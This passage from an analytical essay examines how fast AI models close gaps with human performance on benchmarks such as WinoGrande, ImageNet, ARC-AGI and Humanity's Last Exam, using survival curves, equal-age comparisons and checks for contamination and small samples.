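On WinoGrande, targeted training mattered much more. ST-MoE scored 96.1% after training on WinoGrande's own questions, while the best result the ST-MoE paper lists for a model given no worked examples is 73.4%. But RoBERTa scored only 79.1% after training on WinoGrande's questions too. Since the training questions were much the same, the 17-point difference between RoBERTa and ST-MoE comes mostly from a better general model. Closing the gap with human performance by 2022 required both targeted training and general progress.

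*UNICORN on RAINBOW* (2021) falls in between. Its model was trained on a collection of commonsense benchmarks together, then on each one separately. It scored 5.6 points below people on AlphaNLI, 2.7 on WinoGrande, 2.2 on Cosmos QA and 1.7 on HellaSwag. Microsoft also reported that its DeBERTa model was the first single model to score above people on SuperGLUE.

A closed gap doesn't prove that machines acquired the ability the benchmark was meant to test. In 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned one of the Winograd organisers that the challenge would attract clever tricks for one narrow problem. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's creators, concede that he was right. They cite a study by Elazar and co-authors in which models did much worse with stricter scoring and changes to the training and test format. That study tested only models trained on the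 task, so it is weaker evidence about GPT-3.

### Was the 2019 warning right?

Storks and colleagues warned that newer benchmarks might only need more time or more researchers, and they were mostly right about the benchmarks of 2019. The gaps between human and machine performance on HellaSwag, WinoGrande, AlphaNLI and Cosmos QA were between 15 and 48 points at launch, and within two years they were between 2 and 6.

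The warning was less accurate about the cause. Plenty of time and a fair amount of publicity didn't help with the Winograd Schema Challenge until large pre-trained models arrived, after which progress took only months.

The later history also doesn't show that the new benchmarks were as easy as the old ones. On SQuAD 1.1, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft passed the human exact-match score of 82.3% in January 2018, when the benchmark was about a year and a half old. The four benchmarks from 2019 still had an average gap of about 3 points at a similar age, in early 2021. Comparing benchmarks at the same age gives d − p, which is about 1 point a year here. Models had improved a lot between 2018 and 2021, so p was well above zero, and d must have been too. By this measure, the newer benchmarks were harder for any given model, although models still caught up. This evidence is suggestive at best,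 because the comparison includes only one older benchmark.

### Two long histories: ImageNet and ARC-AGI-1

ImageNet's yearly contest scored systems on top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if any of five guesses is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) traces the error rate:

- 28.2% for the best entry in 2010
- 15.3% for AlexNet in 2012
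- 4.5% for a much deeper network in 2015

Five untrained people, drawn from AI Impacts and their friends, had a median error of 19% on the task. A trained annotator had an error of 5.1%. Machines therefore passed beginners in 2012 and the trained annotator in 2015, five years after the first contest. The second date is slightly uncertain because the annotator labelled only 1,500 images, so chance could easily move that score by 0.6 points, the full margin between the annotator and the machine.

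ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, went unsolved for about as long, even with prize money on offer. The first public contest, in 2020, ended with a top score of about 20%. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes a competition with more than $1 million in prizes, which raised the best score on the private test from 33% to 55.5%. Nobody reached the 85% needed for the grand prize.

General models did far worse than these specialised entries for most of that time. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that they rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the organisers' cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. Average people score about 77%, slightly above the first result and well below the second. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public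 training puzzles, so this improvement wasn't purely general progress either.

Scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose by about 1.4 points a month over its first 61 months, if the 87.5% counts, but by nearly 12 points a month in the roughly seven months from GPT-4o to o3. The puzzles were as hard in 2024 as in 2019, and they had been public the whole time, but developers had learned to train models to reason at length before answering. The average rate of improvement on a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how long after its release a working method appears, which is partly an accident of the release date.

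### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Reported scores on recent benchmarks have risen much faster. The first scores below come from the benchmarks' makers, except for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, for which both scores come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the latest scores for Humanity's Last Exam and the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. Zvi Mowshowitz reports the latest ARC-AGI scores, including the one for ARC-AGI-3 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

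| Benchmark | First score dated | First score (%) | Latest score (%) | Months between | Points per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8 | 74.2 | 22 | 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3 | 95.8 | 18 | 5.2 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5 | 97.6 | 14 | 6.6 |
| Remote Labor Index | October 2025 | 2.5 | 41.3 | 13 | 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (standard setup) | March 2026 | Under 1 | 79 | 8 | 9.8 |

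The setups differ, and some of the differences are large enough to change the speeds:

- On Humanity's Last Exam, the 74.2% is for a model with tools. The starting point is also debatable. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives 13.4% for the best model at release, which would lower the speed to 2.8 points a month.
- Epoch AI revised FrontierMath Tier 4 before the 97.6%, so the first and last scores are not from exactly the same test.
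- The 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index belongs to one model at high effort. The next best models in Anthropic's table score about 21%, and using their score would roughly halve the speed.
- On ARC-AGI-3, a run with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models scored 100%.

Release date has little relation to these scores. The five benchmarks form ten pairs, and the older benchmark has the higher score in five of them, the number expected by chance. The four from 2025 average 77%, and the one from 2026 is at 79%. Models score lower on the oldest, Humanity's Last Exam, than on three of the other four. The type of task seems to matter more. Models now do extremely well on mathematics and puzzles with a checkable answer, and much less well on freelance work that has to satisfy a client.

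These are machine scores, and the gaps between machines and people would look different. Average people score 60% on ARC-AGI-2, so machines are far ahead of them on that test. Humanity's Last Exam has no comparable score from a single group of people who took the whole test.

### Comparing benchmarks at the same age

Measuring progress in points per month exaggerates the difference between old and new benchmarks. Models started at 68.4% on Cosmos QA and could gain only 25.6 points before reaching the human score, while on ARC-AGI-2 they started at 3% and had 97 points to gain. It is fairer to compare the share of the possible gain that models had made on benchmarks of about the same age. The next table does this for benchmarks followed for 18 to 22 months, measuring the possible gain up to the human score for the 2019 benchmarks and up to 100% for the other two.

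| Benchmark | Months | First score (%) | Later score (%) | Target (%) | Share of distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (2019) | 22 | 47.3 | 93.9 | 95.6 | 96% |
| WinoGrande (2019) | 20 | 79.1 | 91.3 | 94.0 | 82% |
| AlphaNLI (2019) | 19 | 68.9 | 87.3 | 92.9 | 77% |
| Cosmos QA (2019) | 18 | 68.4 | 91.8 | 94.0 | 91% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (2025) | 22 | 8 | 74.2 | 100 | 72% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 18 | 3 | 95.8 | 100 | 96% |

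The 2019 benchmarks average 87% and the 2025 ones 84%. On this evidence, progress has not been faster on the 2025 benchmarks than on the 2019 ones. The comparison somewhat understates progress on the newer two, because their target is a perfect score, which is stricter than human parity, and because about 15% of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam are disputed.

Even so, some acceleration is probably real. Models had covered 97% of the distance on FrontierMath Tier 4 after 14 months and 79% on ARC-AGI-3 after 8 months. On ImageNet, they had covered 56% of the distance to the trained annotator two years after its first contest. But HellaSwag's record shows that models could also progress quickly on a benchmark in 2019.

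The speed also depends on when the measurement stops. By Lee's figures, the best score on MMLU rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% with GPT-4 in 2023, and then only to 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so scores had little room left to rise. Gains on Humanity's Last Exam have so far sped up, from about 2.4 points a month up to April 2026, when Lee gave the best score as 44.7%, to about 4.2 a month after that, though tools may account for part of the increase.

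### Why benchmarks seem to fall ever faster

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that evaluations meant to be challenging for years are now saturated in months. Facebook AI's *Introducing a new large scale dynamic data set* said earlier that fixed benchmarks saturate quickly. Its examples were GLUE and SuperGLUE. Models had reached human level on both, and on GLUE they did so in less than a year. Cosmos QA came out a few months after SuperGLUE and still has no parity date, so it can't appear in a list of saturated benchmarks.

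The AI Index chapter includes benchmarks that had not fallen. The best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, and robots succeeded at 12% of real household tasks. Nobody knows yet how long such benchmarks will last, so an average time to fall leaves them out. It leaves out more benchmarks from recent years, because a one-year-old benchmark is counted only if it fell within a year.

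Suppose that researchers release four benchmarks every January, and that machines match human performance on one of each year's four after 1 year, one after 2, one after 4 and one after 6, so progress is no faster on newer groups than on older ones. The table shows how four of the groups would look in January 2026.

| Released | Years observed | Falls seen after | Average over the fallen (years) |
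|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1, 2, 4 and 6 years | 3.25 |
| 2022 | 4 | 1, 2 and 4 years | 2.33 |
| 2024 | 2 | 1 and 2 years | 1.50 |
| 2025 | 1 | 1 year | 1.00 |

Benchmarks seem to fall more than three times as fast as they used to, although the true average is 3.25 years in every group.

Statisticians call an observation like this right-censored, meaning that it ended before the event happened, so only a minimum time is known. The problem first came up in estimates of human lifespan, where many of the people in the data are still alive. It also arises when someone stops a computer program before it finishes. *SATzilla* (2011), which predicts how long such programs will run, recommends using the time of an unfinished run as a lower bound. The alternatives are to drop the run or to treat it as if it had finished when it was stopped. In the example, dropping the six benchmarks that have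 not fallen gives an average of 2.4 years, and treating them as if they fell in January 2026 gives 2.2.

A survival curve uses the unfinished cases properly. It estimates S(t), the share of benchmarks still standing at age t. *Too much information* (2022) gives the standard formula, the Kaplan–Meier estimator:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) over all ages tᵢ up to t at which something fell

Here dᵢ is the number of benchmarks that fell at age tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number still standing and under observation just before. For the 16 benchmarks in the example:

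| Age (years) | Standing and observed (n) | Falls (d) | Share still standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4 | 12/16 = 75% |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 75% × 6/9 = 50% |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 50% × 2/4 = 25% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 25% × 0/1 = 0% |

The number under observation drops from 16 to 9 because four benchmarks fell at age 1 and the other three from 2025 are too new to provide data for age 2. The curve matches the true pattern exactly, and the area under it is 3.25 years, the true average.

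The same method works on the five recent benchmarks, counting a score of at least 90% on the standard setup as a fall. FrontierMath Tier 4 fell by month 14 and ARC-AGI-2 by month 18, an average of 16 months. The other three have not fallen after 8, 13 and 22 months. Only three benchmarks were under observation at month 14 and two at month 18, so the curve drops to 2/3 and then to half of that, or 1/3. An estimated third of such benchmarks therefore last longer than 18 months, and how much longer is unknown. If the adapted run on ARC-AGI-3 counts as a fall, that share drops to 27%. These figures are very rough, and people talk about these five benchmarks partly because models improved on them so fast.

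A survival curve also assumes that benchmarks that are no longer tracked have the same prospects as those that are, and this assumption often fails. Developers stop reporting a benchmark when its scores stop rising, and leaderboards close. Cosmos QA should therefore count as surviving only up to its last test. Counting it as surviving until today would make it look harder than it is, since nobody has tested it recently.

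Snapshot studies avoid censoring but don't show how long each benchmark took to saturate. Within their own data, Akhtar and colleagues' regression rated a saturated benchmark above an unsaturated one about 98% of the time, but it treats a benchmark that saturated after three months the same as one that took three years. To test whether benchmarks now saturate faster, researchers would need to list benchmarks at release, before anyone knew which ones would saturate, and run a current model on all of them at regular intervals.

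## How to read a gap-versus-year plot: a worked example

A chart from 2025 is a good one for trying out the checks that the earlier sections suggest. In August 2025, Deveci and Ataman collected the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reported for their own models on 52 reasoning benchmarks for their paper *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025). They counted a benchmark as passed if any of the models had scored 80% or higher, and models had passed 27 of the 52.

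Two pie charts show the release years of the passed and unpassed benchmarks. They aren't strictly gap plots, because they leave out human scores, but readers may draw the same conclusion from them about old and new benchmarks. The counts below are based on the paper's percentages and the years in its list of benchmarks.

| Release year | Benchmarks | Passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2023 | 18 | 16 | 89% |
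| 2024 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| 2025 | 18 | 3 | 17% |

Deveci and Ataman conclude that models have already passed nearly all benchmarks from before 2025. That slightly overstates the result, since the figure is 24 of 34, or 71%. They describe a cycle in which models quickly master older benchmarks and new ones replace them.

They are more careful about the cause. Models often score lower on a new benchmark, and Deveci and Ataman say this may be because the benchmark is harder or because contamination had inflated scores on earlier ones. They don't choose between these explanations, and their chart couldn't show which is right, because both would produce the same pattern.

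Some of the release years also understate the age of the questions. MATH-500 is listed under 2024, but it is a subset of MATH, which came out in 2021. MMMLU, also listed under 2024, is a translation of the older MMLU. Anyone interested in how long the questions have been public would move both to the oldest group.

### The measurement date and the threshold

Deveci and Ataman give their measurement date but name only two of the 25 unpassed benchmarks in their text, so the chart is hard to update exactly. They expected models to pass many of the 25 within a year or two, and models have already done so on the hardest part of FrontierMath. A chart made now would have fewer unpassed benchmarks from 2024 and 2025.

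The choice of an 80% threshold matters too. The 74.2% that Anthropic reported on Humanity's Last Exam would pass a threshold of 70% but not 80%.

Passing 80% is also different from saturation, although Deveci and Ataman call it that. By their count, models had passed 80% on BIG-Bench Hard by August 2025, but Akhtar and colleagues list it among the benchmarks that remain unsaturated despite their age.

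### Human baselines

The paper includes no human scores, and adding them would change how one of its two old exceptions looks. The exceptions are ActivityNet (2015) and EgoSchema (2023), both of which test the understanding of videos. EgoSchema has over 5,000 multiple-choice questions about three-minute clips. Mangalam, Akshkulakov and Malik (2023), in *EgoSchema*, tested people under several conditions:

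- 67.0% with a limit of one minute
- 68.0% with a limit of three minutes
- 75.0% with no constraints
- 76.2% when people watched the video before reading the question

The 80% threshold is therefore higher than every human score. *HCQA @ Ego4D EgoSchema Challenge 2024* (2024) describes a competition entry that scored 75%, the same as people working without constraints and 1.2 points below the best human score. The human scores come from five to nine hours of video, or roughly 100 to 180 clips, so the 1.2-point difference could easily be due to chance.

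Machines had thus roughly matched people on EgoSchema a year before Deveci and Ataman counted it as unsolved, so in a gap plot it would fit the trend instead of breaking it. HellaSwag has the opposite problem, because people score 95.6% on it and a model could pass the threshold while still more than 15 points behind them.

### Scores at launch

A fixed threshold ignores where a benchmark started. The table shows three hypothetical benchmarks.

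| Benchmark | Launch score (%) | Score now (%) | Gain (points) | Gain (log-odds) | Passed 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 81 | 11 | 0.60 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 81 | 76 | 4.39 | Yes |
| C | 5 | 79 | 74 | 4.27 | No |

Models have made almost the same progress on B and C, but B falls on the same side of the threshold as A. If models gained one unit of log-odds a year, they would pass 80% after about six months on a benchmark where they scored 70% at launch, and after more than four years on one where they scored 5%.

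Some researchers now recommend that benchmarks launch with very low scores. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) calls a benchmark "already dead" if the top model scores 80% at launch, and recommends aiming for 0.1% to 10%. It also cites SWE-bench creator Ofir Press, who suggests questions so hard that models would still score zero if they became three times better. If builders have moved toward lower launch scores, newer benchmarks would take longer to pass even if models improved at a constant rate.

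Deveci and Ataman don't list launch scores. EgoSchema's was 32.1%, compared with 20% for guessing, and Humanity's Last Exam started at about 8%. Someone would have to collect the rest from the original papers. If the newer benchmarks started much lower, part of the pattern would come from how builders chose their questions.

### Scores at equal age

In August 2025, the benchmarks from 2025 were at most 8 months old, those from 2024 were between 8 and 20 months old, and the rest were older. The three groups barely overlap in age, so the chart can't show whether models passed fewer of the 2025 benchmarks because of how those benchmarks were designed or because they were new.

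Some later scores allow a rough comparison. In June 2026, the 2025 benchmarks were about as old as the 2024 ones had been when Deveci and Ataman made their chart. Five of them appear in the results that Anthropic published that month for its model Claude Mythos 5:

- GraphWalks, which requires tracing links in a large network: 91.1%
- BrowseComp, which requires finding obscure facts online: 88.0%
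- Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command-line environment: 88.0%, on a later version
- Humanity's Last Exam: 64.5% with tools
- HealthBench, which covers medical conversations: 62.7%

Three of the five 2025 benchmarks had passed 80%, compared with 8 of the 16 from 2024 at a similar age. This suggests that the 2025 benchmarks are lasting about as long as those from 2024, which would mean that difficulty has risen roughly as fast as models have improved.

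That conclusion is tentative. With five benchmarks, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The GraphWalks score is for one of its shorter tasks, and on the longest version of that task Mythos 5 scored 79.4%, just under the threshold.

Benchmarks of the same age can also differ a lot. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* says that GPQA lasted about two years, while o1 completely saturated some supposedly hard maths benchmarks on release. The speaker attributes GPQA's success partly to having many experts check each question.

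### One set of models for every benchmark

To compare difficulty, researchers would need the same models' scores on all 52 benchmarks. The paper plots results for 42 model versions, but each company reports a different set of benchmarks and changes that set from one model to the next. The method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* can estimate difficulty from incomplete scores like these, although a benchmark would still look easier after years of work on it.

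One reason to want such a comparison is that task type varies with benchmark age. Deveci and Ataman found that models rarely passed 80% on coding or on what they call LLM-specific capabilities, such as tool use and factual accuracy. Of the 20 benchmarks in those two categories, 17 date from 2024 or 2025, compared with 17 of the other 32.

Part of the apparent effect of a benchmark's release year may come from a shift in subject matter. Companies now sell models that write code and use tools, and they have adopted benchmarks that test those skills. If the same models did equally badly on old and new coding benchmarks, the subject would be a better explanation than the year.

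### The amount of work on each benchmark

The paper doesn't count how much work went into each benchmark. The number of models with a reported score, which can be read off the plots, would be a rough substitute. But Deveci and Ataman note that companies often stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. Anthropic, for example, plans to drop GPQA Diamond after scoring 94.1%. A benchmark with few recent scores may be either solved or neglected. Controlling for the number of scores could also hide part of the effect of age.

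The number of attempts is especially important because a benchmark counts as passed once any model succeeds. Suppose that all benchmarks are equally hard and that each new model has a 5% chance of passing any benchmark that earlier models have not. The share of benchmarks passed would be 19% after 4 models, 51% after 14 and 88% after 42.

Those shares are close to the 17%, 50% and 89% in the chart. The example is unrealistic, since models improve and companies don't test every model on every benchmark. But it shows that more attempts alone could produce a pattern this strong.

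### Training cutoffs

Deveci and Ataman raise contamination as a possible cause but don't compare benchmark release dates with training cutoffs. Some of the companies publish their models' cutoffs, so researchers could sort many of the scores by whether the benchmark was released before or after the model's cutoff, using several models with different cutoffs as Li and Flanigan did.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software engineering problems, shows why this check is needed. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that scores on it increasingly reflect models' exposure to the code repositories the problems come from. SWE-bench Pro, a later version, requires larger code changes and has fewer publicly available answers.

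| Model | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWE-bench Pro (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5 | 80.3 | 15.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6 | 69.2 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6 | 54.2 | 26.4 |

All three models score lower on the newer version, but its builders made the problems harder and also reduced the chance that the models had seen them in training. We can't tell from these scores how much each change contributed to the drop. Testing the models on problems as hard as the old ones but written after their training cutoffs would separate the two effects.

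A new test can also be easy for the best models. Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad took place in March, after Anthropic had collected almost all of the model's training data, so exposure can hardly explain the score. A plot that included the olympiad would show a near-perfect score at its most recent date, but the olympiad is a very small benchmark, with only six problems.

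### Small samples

Most plots of this kind have few points, so chance alone can produce a noticeable tilt. With n benchmarks, a correlation is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than

t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is a standard value that depends slightly on n. For 20 benchmarks t is 2.10, so the correlation has to exceed 2.10 / √(2.10² + 18) = 0.44. The last column below shows how often a study would detect a real but modest correlation of 0.3.

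| Benchmarks | Correlation needed | Chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.60 | 14% |
| 20 | 0.44 | 25% |
| 43 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 60 | 0.25 | 65% |

A plot of 20 benchmarks would miss a trend of this size three times out of four, so finding no significant trend is weak evidence that there is none.

Related benchmarks reduce the effective sample size. Deveci and Ataman's list has four versions of MMLU, two years of AIME, and pairs such as GSM8K and its translation MGSM. Counting each of the seven clearest families as one benchmark reduces the total from 52 to 43. This hardly matters for their chart, because the correlation between release group and failure to pass is about 0.60, twice what 43 independent benchmarks would need for statistical significance. The pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the correlation alone doesn't establish its cause.

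A single outlier can matter much more. For the eleven benchmarks in the table of 2019 scores, the correlation between release year and the best model's gap is 0.71, which is significant. Adding the Winograd Schema Challenge, which was proposed in 2011 and has a gap of about 22.5 points, reduces the correlation to 0.02. It has this much influence because it is much older than the rest. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the values, falls less, from 0.80 to 0.56. Both correlations are worth calculating, and worth recalculating with each benchmark left out in turn.

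### Patterns and what would explain them

The table lists patterns that readers are likely to come across, with the measurement that would do most to separate the explanations.

| Pattern | Explanations it leaves open | Deciding measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps are smaller on older benchmarks | Newer ones are harder; older ones have had more work or exposure | Scores on new questions written to the old benchmarks' recipe |
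| Gaps jump at the most recent release year | Builders changed their methods; every benchmark has a large gap at first | The same plot two years later |
| Models have passed a fixed threshold mostly on older benchmarks | Newer ones started lower; models have had less time | Scores at launch and at the same later age |
| An old benchmark still has a large gap | It is hard; nobody has tested recent models on it | A current model's score |
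| Scores drop on a benchmark's successor | The successor is harder; exposure had raised the old scores | Scores on unseen questions that people find as hard as the old ones |
| Gaps are larger on benchmarks with expert baselines | Machines do worse on them; the human standard is higher | Scores from the same group of people on all the benchmarks |
| There is no clear trend | Age and difficulty don't matter; the sample is too small or has an outlier | The same plot with many more unrelated benchmarks |
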